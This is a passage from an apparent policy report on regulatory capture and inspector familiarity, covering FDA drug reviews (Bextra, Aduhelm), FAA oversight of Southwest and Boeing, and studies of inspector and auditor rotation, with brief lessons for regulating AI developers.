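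The safety staff were not always right, and they sometimes disagreed with one another. Managers in the safety office disagreed with the recommendation on Arava, which stayed on the market with stronger warnings. In 2001, the safety office concluded that reports from doctors and patients could not establish that Vioxx caused heart problems, because many people with arthritis are elderly and have heart disease anyway. This weakens the case that the approving office ignored a clear internal warning about Vioxx that year.

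Bextra, a similar painkiller, is a better example. Safety staff compared it with related drugs and found that its rate of serious skin reactions was 8 to 13 times higher. In March 2004 they recommended the strongest warning, but the approving division took about five months to agree. In 2005 the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug. Specialists who covered a whole class of drugs could see that one product was unusually dangerous, which is the main expected advantage of grouping staff by subject, but they lost time persuading the division that had approved it.

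GAO did not attribute the approving divisions' conduct to industry influence. Deadlines for new applications, a preference for clinical trials and reluctance to revisit a decision could produce the same delays without it. GAO recommended that the FDA track safety concerns until it resolved them, clarify when safety staff could address advisers, and improve its procedure for internal disputes, which nobody had used. It also suggested that Congress consider letting the FDA require more studies after approval. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2007) presented the findings to Congress again, and later that year Congress gave the FDA broader power to require studies after approval.

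### Aducanumab and the neuroscience office

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an independent analysis indicated they were unlikely to succeed. Two months later, Biogen's head of research discussed the findings with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, at a conference. In June, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse the data together.

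Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, then under Democratic control, spent 18 months investigating what followed. According to their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020. The true number is unknown because the FDA had no complete record. Biogen kept notes of the joint working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency. The investigators found no official record of 66 calls and email exchanges beyond emails arranging them.

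The FDA's statisticians had doubts early on. The two trials partly contradicted each other, and in September 2019 a statistical reviewer concluded that they did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. From about October, the statisticians were no longer invited to the working group.

The neuroscience office and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the outside advisers. Only the FDA's cancer office had used such documents before, and its staff said they would hesitate to use one when FDA reviewers disagreed. The statisticians learned of the document two or three days before their comments were due. FDA staff wrote one paragraph themselves and then asked Biogen to move it into the company's part of the document.

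None of the 11 advisers recommended approval in November 2020. In April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback. After considering ordinary approval for nine months, the FDA switched within about three weeks to accelerated approval. This lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a substitute measure, in this case amyloid plaque, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA did not consult the outside advisers or the council about using accelerated approval. At the final briefing the head of biostatistics dissented, finding too little evidence for any type of approval. The head of the drug centre and several other senior officials were in favour, and the FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021.

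Three of the outside advisers resigned in protest. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it, but several large hospitals and insurers would not use or pay for the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen earned only $3 million from Aduhelm in 2021 and gave up the drug in 2024.

A disease office can therefore become as involved with one company as a team assigned to that company. The FDA's internal review found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was appropriate because patients had no drug that altered the course of the disease. After the House investigation, the FDA again said its officials had acted appropriately and that it had begun carrying out the recommendations, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's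 drug* (2022). The hope that removing amyloid would help was also plausible. In September 2022, Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that a related antibody, lecanemab, had slowed patients' decline in a large trial.

In their main findings, the House committees did not say that officials acted for personal gain. Dunn's staff may have sincerely believed in the drug, which would fit either Kwak's idea of cultural capture or ordinary scientific optimism. The year of joint work makes cultural capture more plausible but does not prove it.

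The statisticians kept their independence better because they belonged to a separate office with its own director. The neuroscience staff could leave them out of meetings but could not make them change their conclusion, and their dissent reached the head of the drug centre. Carmen Segarra had no such support at the New York Fed. But the statisticians, like the safety staff who had studied Bextra, could only advise, and the officials with the final say overruled them.

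### Reputation and repeated dealings

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, explains much of the relationship between the FDA and drug companies without relying on the idea of regulatory capture. In his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, he argued that FDA officials work to protect the agency's standing with scientists, doctors, patients and politicians, and that this standing gives the agency much of its power. Companies also have reputations to protect, because they will need the FDA's approval again.

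Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire. Even a profitable company therefore depends on future approvals, which are more likely and faster if the FDA thinks well of the company. Relatively few firms develop drugs for any one disease, so a company and a division may well deal with each other again.

A made-up example shows when this discourages cheating. In simplified form:

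expected loss = chance of discovery × number of later drugs × cost of delay to each

Suppose a company could gain $100 million by hiding a bad trial result, and the FDA would discover this one time in four. If discovery would cost the company $200 million in delays on each of three later drugs, the expected loss is $150 million, so the company is better off being honest. If it has only one later drug, the expected loss is $50 million, and it gains by hiding the result. This deterrent is therefore weakest for small companies with a single product, and for any product worth more than everything else the company might sell. Biogen thought Aduhelm might bring in as much as $18 billion a year.

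This theory also gives an innocent explanation for decisions that look like favours. If an established company gets faster answers than a newcomer, reviewers may simply have learned from earlier applications that its data are reliable. The FDA's response when a company proves unreliable should show which explanation is right, since a regulator that relies on reputation would become stricter with the company, while a captured one would carry on as before.

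The evidence for the theory is mixed. In the Aduhelm case, the FDA suggested a label covering everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. Biogen's staff worried that the drug's safety in sicker patients was unknown and that the company could lose credibility, but according to internal papers, the company did not plan to object. This deference fits Carpenter's theory, since Biogen also had to bring lecanemab before the FDA. But a broad label was also likely to bring in more customers, which gave Biogen another reason to accept it.

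The FDA's power over companies seems to fall once it has approved their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. If a good reputation were always worth protecting, the companies should have done better. Carpenter and Ezell otherwise rely mainly on mathematical models and general features of the drug industry, which make the mechanism plausible but do not measure how much of the FDA's behaviour it explains.

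A theory based on the agency's own reputation is even harder to test, because it can explain either decision on aducanumab after the fact. FDA officials could have approved the drug to satisfy patients who had waited decades for a treatment, or rejected it to keep the respect of scientists. The theory is more useful as a warning that staff in a disease office may care as much about what patients and fellow specialists think of them as about what companies think.

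### Staff losses in 2025 and 2026

A company's reputation with the FDA depends on reviewers who remember its past conduct. Many of them left in 2025, when the agency laid off staff and offered others early retirement. In November 2026, Bilodeau reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the FDA was still rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions and that companies were finding the agency harder to deal with. The agency keeps its written files when reviewers leave, but a new reviewer may not know which companies' assurances have proved unreliable.

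The leadership also changed repeatedly. In September 2026 the drug centre got a permanent head after almost two years of turnover in the agency's top ranks (Jensen, 2026, *FDA gains 'continuity' as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders*). Commissioner Marty Makary had resigned earlier in the year. By December the FDA again had an acting commissioner, and some analysts expected it to have no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

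Simple Reform also moves personnel, finance and information technology from the centres to a central operations office. AABB's *FDA Publishes Notice on Agency Reorganization* (2026) notes that the official notice covers reporting relationships and delegations of authority as well. The disease divisions remain the basis of drug review, but with over 1,000 jobs open across the agency, a division could lose much of the expertise that justifies having it. A narrow specialism may depend on two or three people whom colleagues in neighbouring divisions cannot easily replace.

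### What reviewers of single products miss

Carpenter and Ezell write that drug regulators govern "the molecule even more than the firm". The project manager is the company's contact for an application, and the reviewers' conclusions go into that application's file. If a company supervised its trial contractors badly, three divisions might each find a few missing patient records, but no reviewer has the job of comparing the divisions' files.

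Reviewers also depend on what a company puts in its application. Biogen's staff recorded concerns about the broad label in March and July 2020, but the company apparently did not share them with the FDA. Congressional investigators, who could demand internal documents, found these concerns while reviewing more than 500,000 pages from Biogen and the FDA. An examiner who regularly read a company's internal presentations would have had a better chance of finding them in time, though JPMorgan's examiners had access to revealing reports and did not follow up on them.

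The FDA and the public often see little of the drugs that companies abandon, which seldom matters because an abandoned drug harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unreleased AI model could still cause harm, because someone could steal it and the training itself may create risks. Users can also modify a released model until the regulator's test results no longer apply to it, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. These differences complicate proposals to license AI models as the FDA licenses drugs. A regulator whose teams examined only finished models would also miss much of what a developer does between releases, including how it guards its models and uses them internally.

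## Federal Aviation Administration offices for single airlines and manufacturers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Anthropic used as a model for AI testing in a 2026 proposal, oversees US airlines and aircraft makers. It has a separate office for each large airline and another for Boeing. Engineers elsewhere in the agency specialize in subjects such as aircraft structures and flight controls. The FAA therefore sometimes has to choose between the judgement of a company's office and that of the specialist engineers.

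### Offices for single airlines

In 2008 the US transportation secretary asked five outsiders to review the FAA's approach to safety. *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008) reports that most airline inspectors belonged to a certificate management office that dealt with one airline. The office for United Airlines, for example, oversaw United's operations worldwide. Its inspectors worked on United full time, often for many years.

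The usual argument for this arrangement is that airlines differ. Some fly mostly over salt water, and some carry fish, whose brine can leak and corrode the hold. Each airline writes a maintenance manual to suit its own needs, and the FAA checks that the manual is adequate without requiring it to match other airlines' manuals. An inspector who works on one airline learns its manual and its peculiarities.

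The arrangement also makes oversight inconsistent. Planes queuing to take off from an icy New England airport may follow different de-icing rules, because each airline's FAA office interprets the requirements for itself. A repair shop that services the same type of plane for three airlines has to follow three manuals and receive inspectors from three FAA offices, each with slightly different standards. The panel asked whether local teams should inspect every plane at an airport, which might also make inspectors less attached to one airline, but it made no recommendation.

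It did think that working on one airline for years increased the risk of regulatory capture. It was somewhat reassured that a crash is a disaster for the airline as well as for its passengers, so both sides want to prevent one. This argument would be weaker for an AI developer if most of the harm from its model fell on outsiders.

The FAA's specialists influence every airline's maintenance through airworthiness directives. A directive orders all operators of a type of aircraft to check for a known danger or repair it by a deadline. The FAA office for each airline then makes sure that the airline complies, and an aircraft that doesn't comply is not allowed to fly.

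### Missed inspections at Southwest Airlines

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later required airlines to inspect older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights once a plane had made 35,000.

On 14 March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft. The next day it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector, who supervised other inspectors in the Southwest office. He did not make the airline ground the planes, according to *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department. Instead he encouraged Southwest to report the violation through a voluntary disclosure programme, which would let it avoid a penalty.

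Southwest flew the aircraft on another 1,451 flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. Several of the flights stopped at airports where mechanics could have done the inspections. When Southwest inspected the planes, it found cracks in five. The Inspector General estimated that 6 million people had flown on the overdue aircraft over a period of up to nine months.

The disclosure programme is meant to uncover hidden problems, and an airline avoids a penalty only if it fixes the underlying cause. The FAA had already accepted several disclosures from Southwest about directives without making sure that the airline had done so. From December 2006 to mid-2008, Southwest violated four directives a total of eight times.

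The number of disclosures says little by itself about safety or about the inspectors. As Stimpson and colleagues explain, it combines two quantities:

disclosures = problems × share of problems reported

An airline that has 40 problems and reports them all makes as many disclosures as one that has 400 and reports a tenth of them. The panel therefore advised the FAA never to use the number of disclosures to measure performance or risk. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if it judged developers by the number of incidents they reported.

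Southwest's main contact with the FAA was a former FAA inspector who had reported to the same supervisor. Within two weeks, he had moved from inspecting the airline to managing its compliance with directives. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the office had developed an "overly collaborative relationship" with Southwest.

Two inspectors in the office, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, reported what had happened. One had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance with directives as early as 2003, and from 2006 had urged the FAA to review the airline's whole system. After he spoke up, someone made an anonymous complaint about him. According to the office's manager, the supervisor indicated that it came from a Southwest representative. Nobody substantiated the complaint, but the FAA took the inspector off oversight work for five months while it investigated. The supervisor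 admitted letting the planes fly, and the FAA moved him to another office.

The FAA's internal reviewers had found by April 2007 that the supervisor was complicit, but the agency did not begin enforcement against Southwest until November. In March 2008, shortly before a congressional hearing on the case, it proposed a $10.2 million fine. Southwest settled for $7.5 million the following year.

The FAA's engineers had already decided that planes with overdue inspections were too dangerous to fly, so lack of expertise doesn't explain this failure. The supervisor had only to apply their decision, but he in effect overruled them without asking them. He could do so because the disclosure programme let the same person accept a report and later close it, and because the office's manager did not realize how serious the violation was.

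Closeness to the airline was only part of the problem. FAA inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives since 1999, and they had not completed 21 key inspections in at least five years. Headquarters had no process to alert managers to these lapses. The problem extended beyond Southwest. In 2005, the Inspector General had found that inspectors failed to complete 26% of planned inspections under the FAA's national system.

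Inspectors had little time for the work. Those who met the 2008 panel estimated that they spent 70–80% of their day at a computer, much of it answering some of the system's 9,000 questions. They had to write an explanation if they answered "no" to a question about whether an airline's procedures were adequate, so answering "yes" was quicker. Many told the panel they did not trust the resulting data.

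### American Airlines and the audit of every carrier

In March 2008 the FAA ordered a horizontal review, in which the office for each airline had to check 10% of the directives that applied to each type of aircraft the airline flew. Inspectors found that wiring in the wheel wells of American Airlines' MD-80s did not meet a directive meant to prevent sparks near a fuel tank. American said it had fixed the problem, but on 7 April inspectors found that 16 of the 17 planes they checked still did not comply. The airline grounded more than 350 aircraft and cancelled 3,100 flights in four days.

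FAA officials heard that they were too friendly with airlines and, within days, that they were too harsh. Almost all the airline officials who spoke to the panel thought that inspectors had suddenly begun to read directives too literally. Inspectors at the FAA's office for American Airlines denied that criticism of the agency had affected them. The case is poor evidence that the office had been lenient before, because the deadline for the wiring work had passed only two weeks before the review began. But the review found a fault that the office had not yet checked for.

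Stimpson and colleagues used the two cases to consider how much discretion an airline's inspectors should have. They opposed making inspectors assess the danger before they could ground a plane that violated a directive, because nobody could define the test clearly enough and airlines would dispute it. Grounding planes without this assessment keeps each airline from renegotiating the specialists' decision, but it also means that a small deviation can stop a whole fleet. The panel therefore suggested that inspectors check airlines' progress before a deadline if the airlines asked.

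### Disagreements among inspectors of the same airline

The panel met more than 400 FAA employees and found that they agreed safety was important but differed sharply over how to achieve it. Some thought close relationships with airlines were dangerous. A larger group thought tough enforcement would make airlines stop sharing information, the same fear that Beim and Segarra encountered at the New York Fed. In the Southwest office, this disagreement had become a feud that lasted for years even though managers tried to end it.

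The panel heard that a single inspector had begun most of the enforcement cases at one major airline. The inspectors all oversaw the same airline, so most of the imbalance probably came from differences between the inspectors or the tasks their managers gave them. The imbalance doesn't show whose approach was right. Airline officials often called enforcement-minded inspectors "rogue", while some colleagues thought those inspectors were the only ones doing their jobs.

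The panel wanted the FAA to look for offices with such lopsided figures and send experienced managers from other regions to review them. An AI regulator with company teams could easily calculate the same figures, as long as each team had enough people to compare.

### The dispute over rotating supervisors

After the Southwest case, the DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA periodically rotate supervisory inspectors. The FAA refused, saying that it was not practical to make inspectors and their families move regularly and that the cost would be too high. It estimated the yearly cost of moving a third of the staff each year:

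| Staff rotated every three years | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Principal inspectors | $12 million |
| Principal inspectors and managers | $27 million |
| All flight inspectors | $129.3 million |

The Inspector General had asked only for supervisors to rotate, so the largest figure is not relevant. Moving principal inspectors every five years instead of every three would cost about $7 million a year at the same price per move. The burden on families is a better objection, because the office for an airline is usually near the airline's headquarters, and an inspector's next airline may be across the country. The Inspector General acknowledged these constraints and suggested alternatives, such as using the FAA's national audits to identify overly friendly inspectors and reassign them.

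The House of Representatives sided with the Inspector General. In July 2008 it voted 392–0 for a bill that would have made principal maintenance inspectors move to another airline's office every five years, as AINonline's *Bill Proposes Distance Between Airlines and FAA* (2008) reported. The bill, which did not become law, would also have told the FAA to stop calling airlines its "customers" and, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 6493 Aviation Safety Enhancement Act of 2008* (2008), created an office to investigate whistleblowers' concerns.

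The outside panel rejected compulsory rotation because it valued inspectors' detailed knowledge of an airline and thought most moves would achieve nothing. It recommended an outside review of any airline office whose managers had stayed the same for more than three years. The FAA would move people only if the review found a reason to.

This would cost less than rotation and preserve more knowledge, but it depends on reviewers spotting a bad relationship and on the agency acting on what they find. At Southwest, reviewers identified the supervisor's part in the violation within weeks, but the FAA took months to act. Rotation doesn't require anyone to prove misconduct first, but this case doesn't show whether it would have prevented the violation. The dispute also took place before researchers had measured, in other industries, how inspectors behave when they keep returning to the same firm.

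The FAA agreed to other changes. A manager now had to approve each voluntary disclosure and confirm the repair before an inspector could close the disclosure. Regional managers would get alerts about overdue inspections, and national teams would audit airlines regularly. The FAA also began writing a rule to bar inspectors, for two years after they left the agency, from representing an airline they had inspected. The manager's approval would have been the most direct safeguard at Southwest, because the supervisor would have had to explain his decision to somebody else.

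The Inspector General and the panel also disagreed about where inspectors should take safety concerns that their managers ignored. The Inspector General wanted an independent office reporting to the head of the FAA or the deputy. The panel thought existing hotlines were enough and doubted that an employee who distrusted all of them would trust another FAA office. But hotlines help only if someone with authority acts on the reports, and the inspectors at Southwest had eventually gone to Congress.

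The FAA's Southwest office drew further criticism in March 2010, when the Department of Transportation confirmed that FAA officials had, for a second time, knowingly let the airline disclose a violation and keep flying unsafe aircraft, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Department of Transportation Again Substantiates Failure of FAA Officials* (2010). The Inspector General began another review in 2018 after debris from a failed engine broke a window on a Southwest flight and killed a passenger, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Inspector General to Audit FAA Oversight of Southwest Airlines* (2018).

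### Delegation and the Boeing office

Aircraft makers do part of the FAA's work. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA decides which checks on a new design to keep and which to delegate. For a delegated check, an authorized employee of the manufacturer compares the design or test result with federal rules and approves it on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer pays that employee, while FAA staff supervise the arrangement and can examine the work.

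Delegation lets the FAA use far more engineers than it could hire, and those engineers know the aircraft well. But the FAA office assigned to a company then spends much of its time supervising other people's checks, and may learn about a design mainly through the company.

Boeing used delegation to certify the 737 MAX. The FAA's dedicated Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. Two MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Countries around the world grounded the plane, and the grounding lasted 20 months, NBC Bay Area reported.

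Investigators traced both crashes partly to flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the plane's nose down without pilot input, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. On both flights, false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly.

Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, so that it could act at low speeds and move the tail surfaces further. The Inspector General's office reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. The people best able to judge how the change affected safety therefore had no chance to object to it.

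*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reported that the FAA missed flaws in the MCAS software while certifying the Boeing 737 MAX in 2015 and 2016. Yet the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* says that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. Poor communication made matters worse, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

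A larger Boeing office might have asked more questions, but it would still have needed someone to notice that the software had changed enough to reopen earlier conclusions, and to tell each group of specialists who had relied on them. An AI regulator would need someone to do the same if a developer gave a model new tools or greater autonomy after the cyber and biological teams had finished their tests.

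### Overruled specialists

FAA specialists did not know enough about MCAS to object to it, but they did object to another part of the MAX's design. FAA engineers worried that fragments from a shattered engine could cut the cables that control the rudder, and they thought the design did not meet a newer safety standard. Boeing argued that changing it was impractical and pointed to the safety record of earlier 737s. FAA managers accepted Boeing's argument. In 2020 investigators for the House transportation committee cited this as one of the cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

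The managers may have been right about the cables, which did not contribute to either crash. A specialist focuses on one danger and may give too little weight to the cost of removing it or to the risks of a late redesign. But a manager who is also responsible for keeping a company's project moving is badly placed to make that judgement alone. The FDA's approval of aducanumab had the same weakness, although the officials who made the final decision were specialists in the disease.

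The FAA's airworthiness directives are a better arrangement for dangers that are already well understood. Specialists decide once for all companies, and a company office has no authority to waive the decision. The Southwest case showed that this works only if someone outside the office checks that the office has complied. New designs are harder because no directive exists yet, so someone must decide case by case. The rudder dispute suggests sending such cases, with both sides' reasons in writing, to an official who does not manage the relationship with the company.

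Specialist tests also need protection from the company's influence. While the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced these tests, even though the FAA was under unusually intense public scrutiny. They also found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review of the crashes.

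In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees may act on the agency's behalf. The FAA also accepted all 14 recommendations in a 2021 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General. Even so, the office doubted that the FAA's structure for overseeing such employees at Boeing could reliably identify future high-risk problems.

### The 2024 door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA responded by putting more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and its fuselage supplier and by limiting 737 production to 38 planes a month.

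Inspectors in a factory, like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, are well placed to catch visible faults such as missing bolts. They would have been much less help with MCAS, because the important facts about it were in design documents and flight-test results.

The FAA has since returned some work to Boeing. It had taken over issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing's delegated staff issue some of them again, with the FAA and Boeing taking alternate weeks. The FAA can now compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's employees on planes from the same production lines. If its inspectors regularly find more faults, that would be evidence that the delegated checks are too lenient. In October 2025 the FAA also raised the production limit to 42 planes a month.

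## Measured effects of sending the same inspector back

When the FAA refused to rotate its inspectors in 2008, neither side could say how much an inspector's judgement changes after years with one firm. Researchers have since measured the effect of repeat visits where there are enough inspections to study, such as at medical-device plants, restaurants and factories that supply global retailers. Most found that inspectors report less, or miss more, when they return to a site they know. A large study of American auditors found no such decline, and some of the best-designed studies measured something close to familiarity rather than familiarity itself.

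### Why a fall in findings is hard to interpret

An inspector who records ten faults on her first visit to a plant and six on her third may have grown lenient, or the plant may have fixed the other four. She may also have stopped noticing things, or learned that some faults are harmless and stopped writing them up so that she can spend longer on the dangerous ones. In simplified form:

findings = faults present × share noticed × share reported

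An inspector's report gives only the product of three terms, which are the number of faults present, the share she notices and the share of those she writes up. Better compliance lowers the first, inattention lowers the second and leniency lowers the third. A sharper focus also lowers the third, but it does no harm if she leaves out only trivial faults. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite older research on government agencies which found that new inspectors, unsure of the risks, wrote up everything, while experienced ones let minor faults pass.

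Researchers can separate these explanations in two ways. They can measure the plant's condition through something the inspector doesn't control, such as later product recalls. Or they can study cases where the inspector was replaced for reasons unrelated to the plant, since the plant's condition shouldn't worsen on the day a new inspector arrives. The second method rules out better compliance as an explanation, but it can't show whether the extra faults a new inspector reports are worth reporting.

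### Returning investigators at medical-device plants

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared the results of 4,767 FDA inspections from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 recalls of devices from 2,244 plants. According to Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* (2017), Ball preferred recalls to counts of violations as a measure because recalls are hard to manipulate.

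When an investigator was new to a plant, a good inspection grade was associated with a 31% lower risk of a recall than a bad one. From the second visit on, the grade did not predict recalls. Whatever the grade, the recall risk was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

Returning investigators gave the worst grade about as often as newcomers did, once the researchers allowed for differences between plants. But the plants that returning investigators inspected went on to have more recalls, which fits investigators missing faults much better than plants fixing them. Siemsen suggested another possibility, that managers who know the investigator let the plant's standards slip.

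In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also done the previous inspection, and each such return was associated with a recall risk about a fifth higher. When a different investigator had visited in between, a return was associated with a risk about 40% lower. If this second result holds up, knowledge of a site is valuable as long as another person regularly checks the first one's work. But it rests on only 423 inspections, and the researchers themselves estimated that never sending an investigator back to the same plant would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

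That projection assumes the repeat visits caused the recalls. The FDA did not assign investigators at random, and they made more repeat visits to plants whose devices need its most demanding form of approval. The researchers adjusted for this and found much the same pattern in routine inspections alone, so investigators were probably not just returning to plants already in trouble. Recalls are also ambiguous, because a recall can mean that a product was bad or that someone finally caught the fault. The sample included only 171 third visits, so the 57% figure is less certain than the 21% figure.

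### Differences between inspectors

A new inspector may find more faults simply because she is stricter than the one she replaced. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson measured such differences in a working paper, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*. They used 14,162 FDA inspections of 3,753 drug factories by 783 investigators from 1990 to 2003 to estimate how likely each investigator was to recommend official action, the FDA's most serious outcome, at otherwise similar factories.

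About 18% of the investigators who could be assessed differed clearly from the average. The strictest was 44 percentage points more likely than the average investigator to recommend official action. The effect of training depended on the course. A course on sterilization raised the probability of official action by about 26 percentage points, while one on making active ingredients lowered it by about 33. Perhaps the second course taught investigators to recognize harmless irregularities.

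Recent practice also made investigators stricter. An investigator who had done ten inspections in the past year was about 20 percentage points more likely to recommend official action than one who had done five, but inspections from the year before that made little difference. This favours having specialists inspect many sites regularly. But Ball, Siemsen and Shah found no clear link between an investigator's experience at other plants and the risk of recalls.

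The working paper has no independent measure of the factories' condition, so it can't show whether strict investigators were right. It also did not track whether an investigator had visited the same factory before, so it measures differences between investigators but does not directly measure the effect of familiarity.

The FDA tried to vary who inspected each factory, partly to prevent capture, so factories faced a series of investigators with different personal standards. Manufacturers and FDA investigators told Macher and colleagues that this rotation discouraged companies from improving their production methods. A factory could defend an unchanged process by arguing that the last investigator had approved it, but it couldn't defend a new process that way.

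In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida and found that, after allowing for these personal differences, a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. An earlier draft, using inspections from 2003 to 2010, found a wider gap when the previous inspector had visited the restaurant more often. Kitchens are unlikely to get dirtier just because the inspector changes, so better compliance probably doesn't explain the lower counts on repeat visits. Jin and Lee think inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. They counted violations, not illnesses, so the extra findings may have done little to protect diners' health.

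### Familiar auditors and larger teams

Short, Toffel and Hugill studied private auditors who check working conditions for companies that buy from factories abroad. Their data cover nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors found fewer violations when their team included someone who had audited the factory before. They also found fewer when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

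Returning auditors might be friendlier with the managers, but Short and colleagues also suggest that people tend to look for what they already know about. An auditor who found blocked fire exits last year may check the exits again and never ask about unpaid overtime, which would feel to the auditor like a sharper focus. The study compares audits that happened in the ordinary course of business, so factories with familiar auditors may have differed in other ways. It also counts only the violations that auditors recorded, so the true state of the factories is unknown.

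*The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2016) provides a cleaner test, using offshore oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. US inspectors fly out by helicopter, and the weather affects how many go. Because the weather doesn't depend on how well a company runs its platform, it helps separate the effect of team size from any tendency to send larger teams to platforms the agency distrusts. When the weather changed the size of the team, an extra inspector led to more recorded violations and heavier penalties for each one.

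Having a second inspector look for violations explains why more are found, but not why the penalties are heavier. Inspectors may find it harder to let a company off when a colleague is watching, which would support the NRC's practice of posting at least two resident inspectors to each plant. The weather-based evidence concerns team size, not familiarity. An earlier draft of the study, *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, examined familiarity using the merger of two inspection offices, which sent inspectors to platforms they did not know. It found that inspectors imposed lighter penalties on offenders they knew better. This evidence comes from a single merger, and the version published in a journal no longer had "familiarity" in its title.

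### Bank examiners

The newest studies of banks use rotation between agencies. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this schedule to compare federal and state supervisors of the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. Because the schedule did not depend on the banks' condition, the difference must come mostly from the supervisors.

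Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, applied the same idea to the 2008 financial crisis. Some banks on the rotating schedule happened to get the stricter federal examiners early in the crisis, and the stricter supervision made them recognize more of their losses.

Agarwal, Morais, Seru and Shue (2024) found that an examiner's identity helps predict a bank's rating even when the bank's finances are held constant. They also found that examiners' personal judgements have large, lasting effects on how much capital a bank holds and how much it lends. Banks respond to the uncertainty this creates by behaving more cautiously.

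These studies show that who examines a bank matters a great deal. But a state agency may be lenient because of local politics or a small budget, and none of the studies follows one examiner at one bank over time. The five-year limit for heads of large-bank teams and the seven-year limit for nuclear resident inspectors therefore rest mainly on judgement, as does GAO's more recent advice that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rotate the case managers who oversee large banks. GAO based that advice partly on examiners' accounts of managers who overrode their assessments, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

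### Mandatory rotation of auditors

Company auditors provide better evidence on tenure, because several countries legally require the partner who leads an audit to hand over after a fixed number of years. China has had a five-year limit since 2004. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied how often auditors there made corrections to a company's accounts, known as audit adjustments. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the incoming partner's first year, as would be expected if new partners notice errors that their predecessors missed. They were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year.

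The rise in the last year is the more revealing result. The departing partner knew the company as well as ever and had the same relationship with its managers, but would soon hand the files to a successor who would see any mistakes. Since the law set the date, the company's accounts had no obvious reason to get worse that year. The partner had probably been letting some errors pass and stopped when a successor was about to see them. If so, a regulator could get part of the benefit of rotation by having a second team review the files, without reassigning anyone.

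The size of the effect is harder to judge. Accounting and Business (2018) reports that auditors changed the accounts in three-quarters of cases just before or after a rotation, but this figure means little without the rate in ordinary years. Adjustments also measure only what auditors corrected, not how many errors remained.

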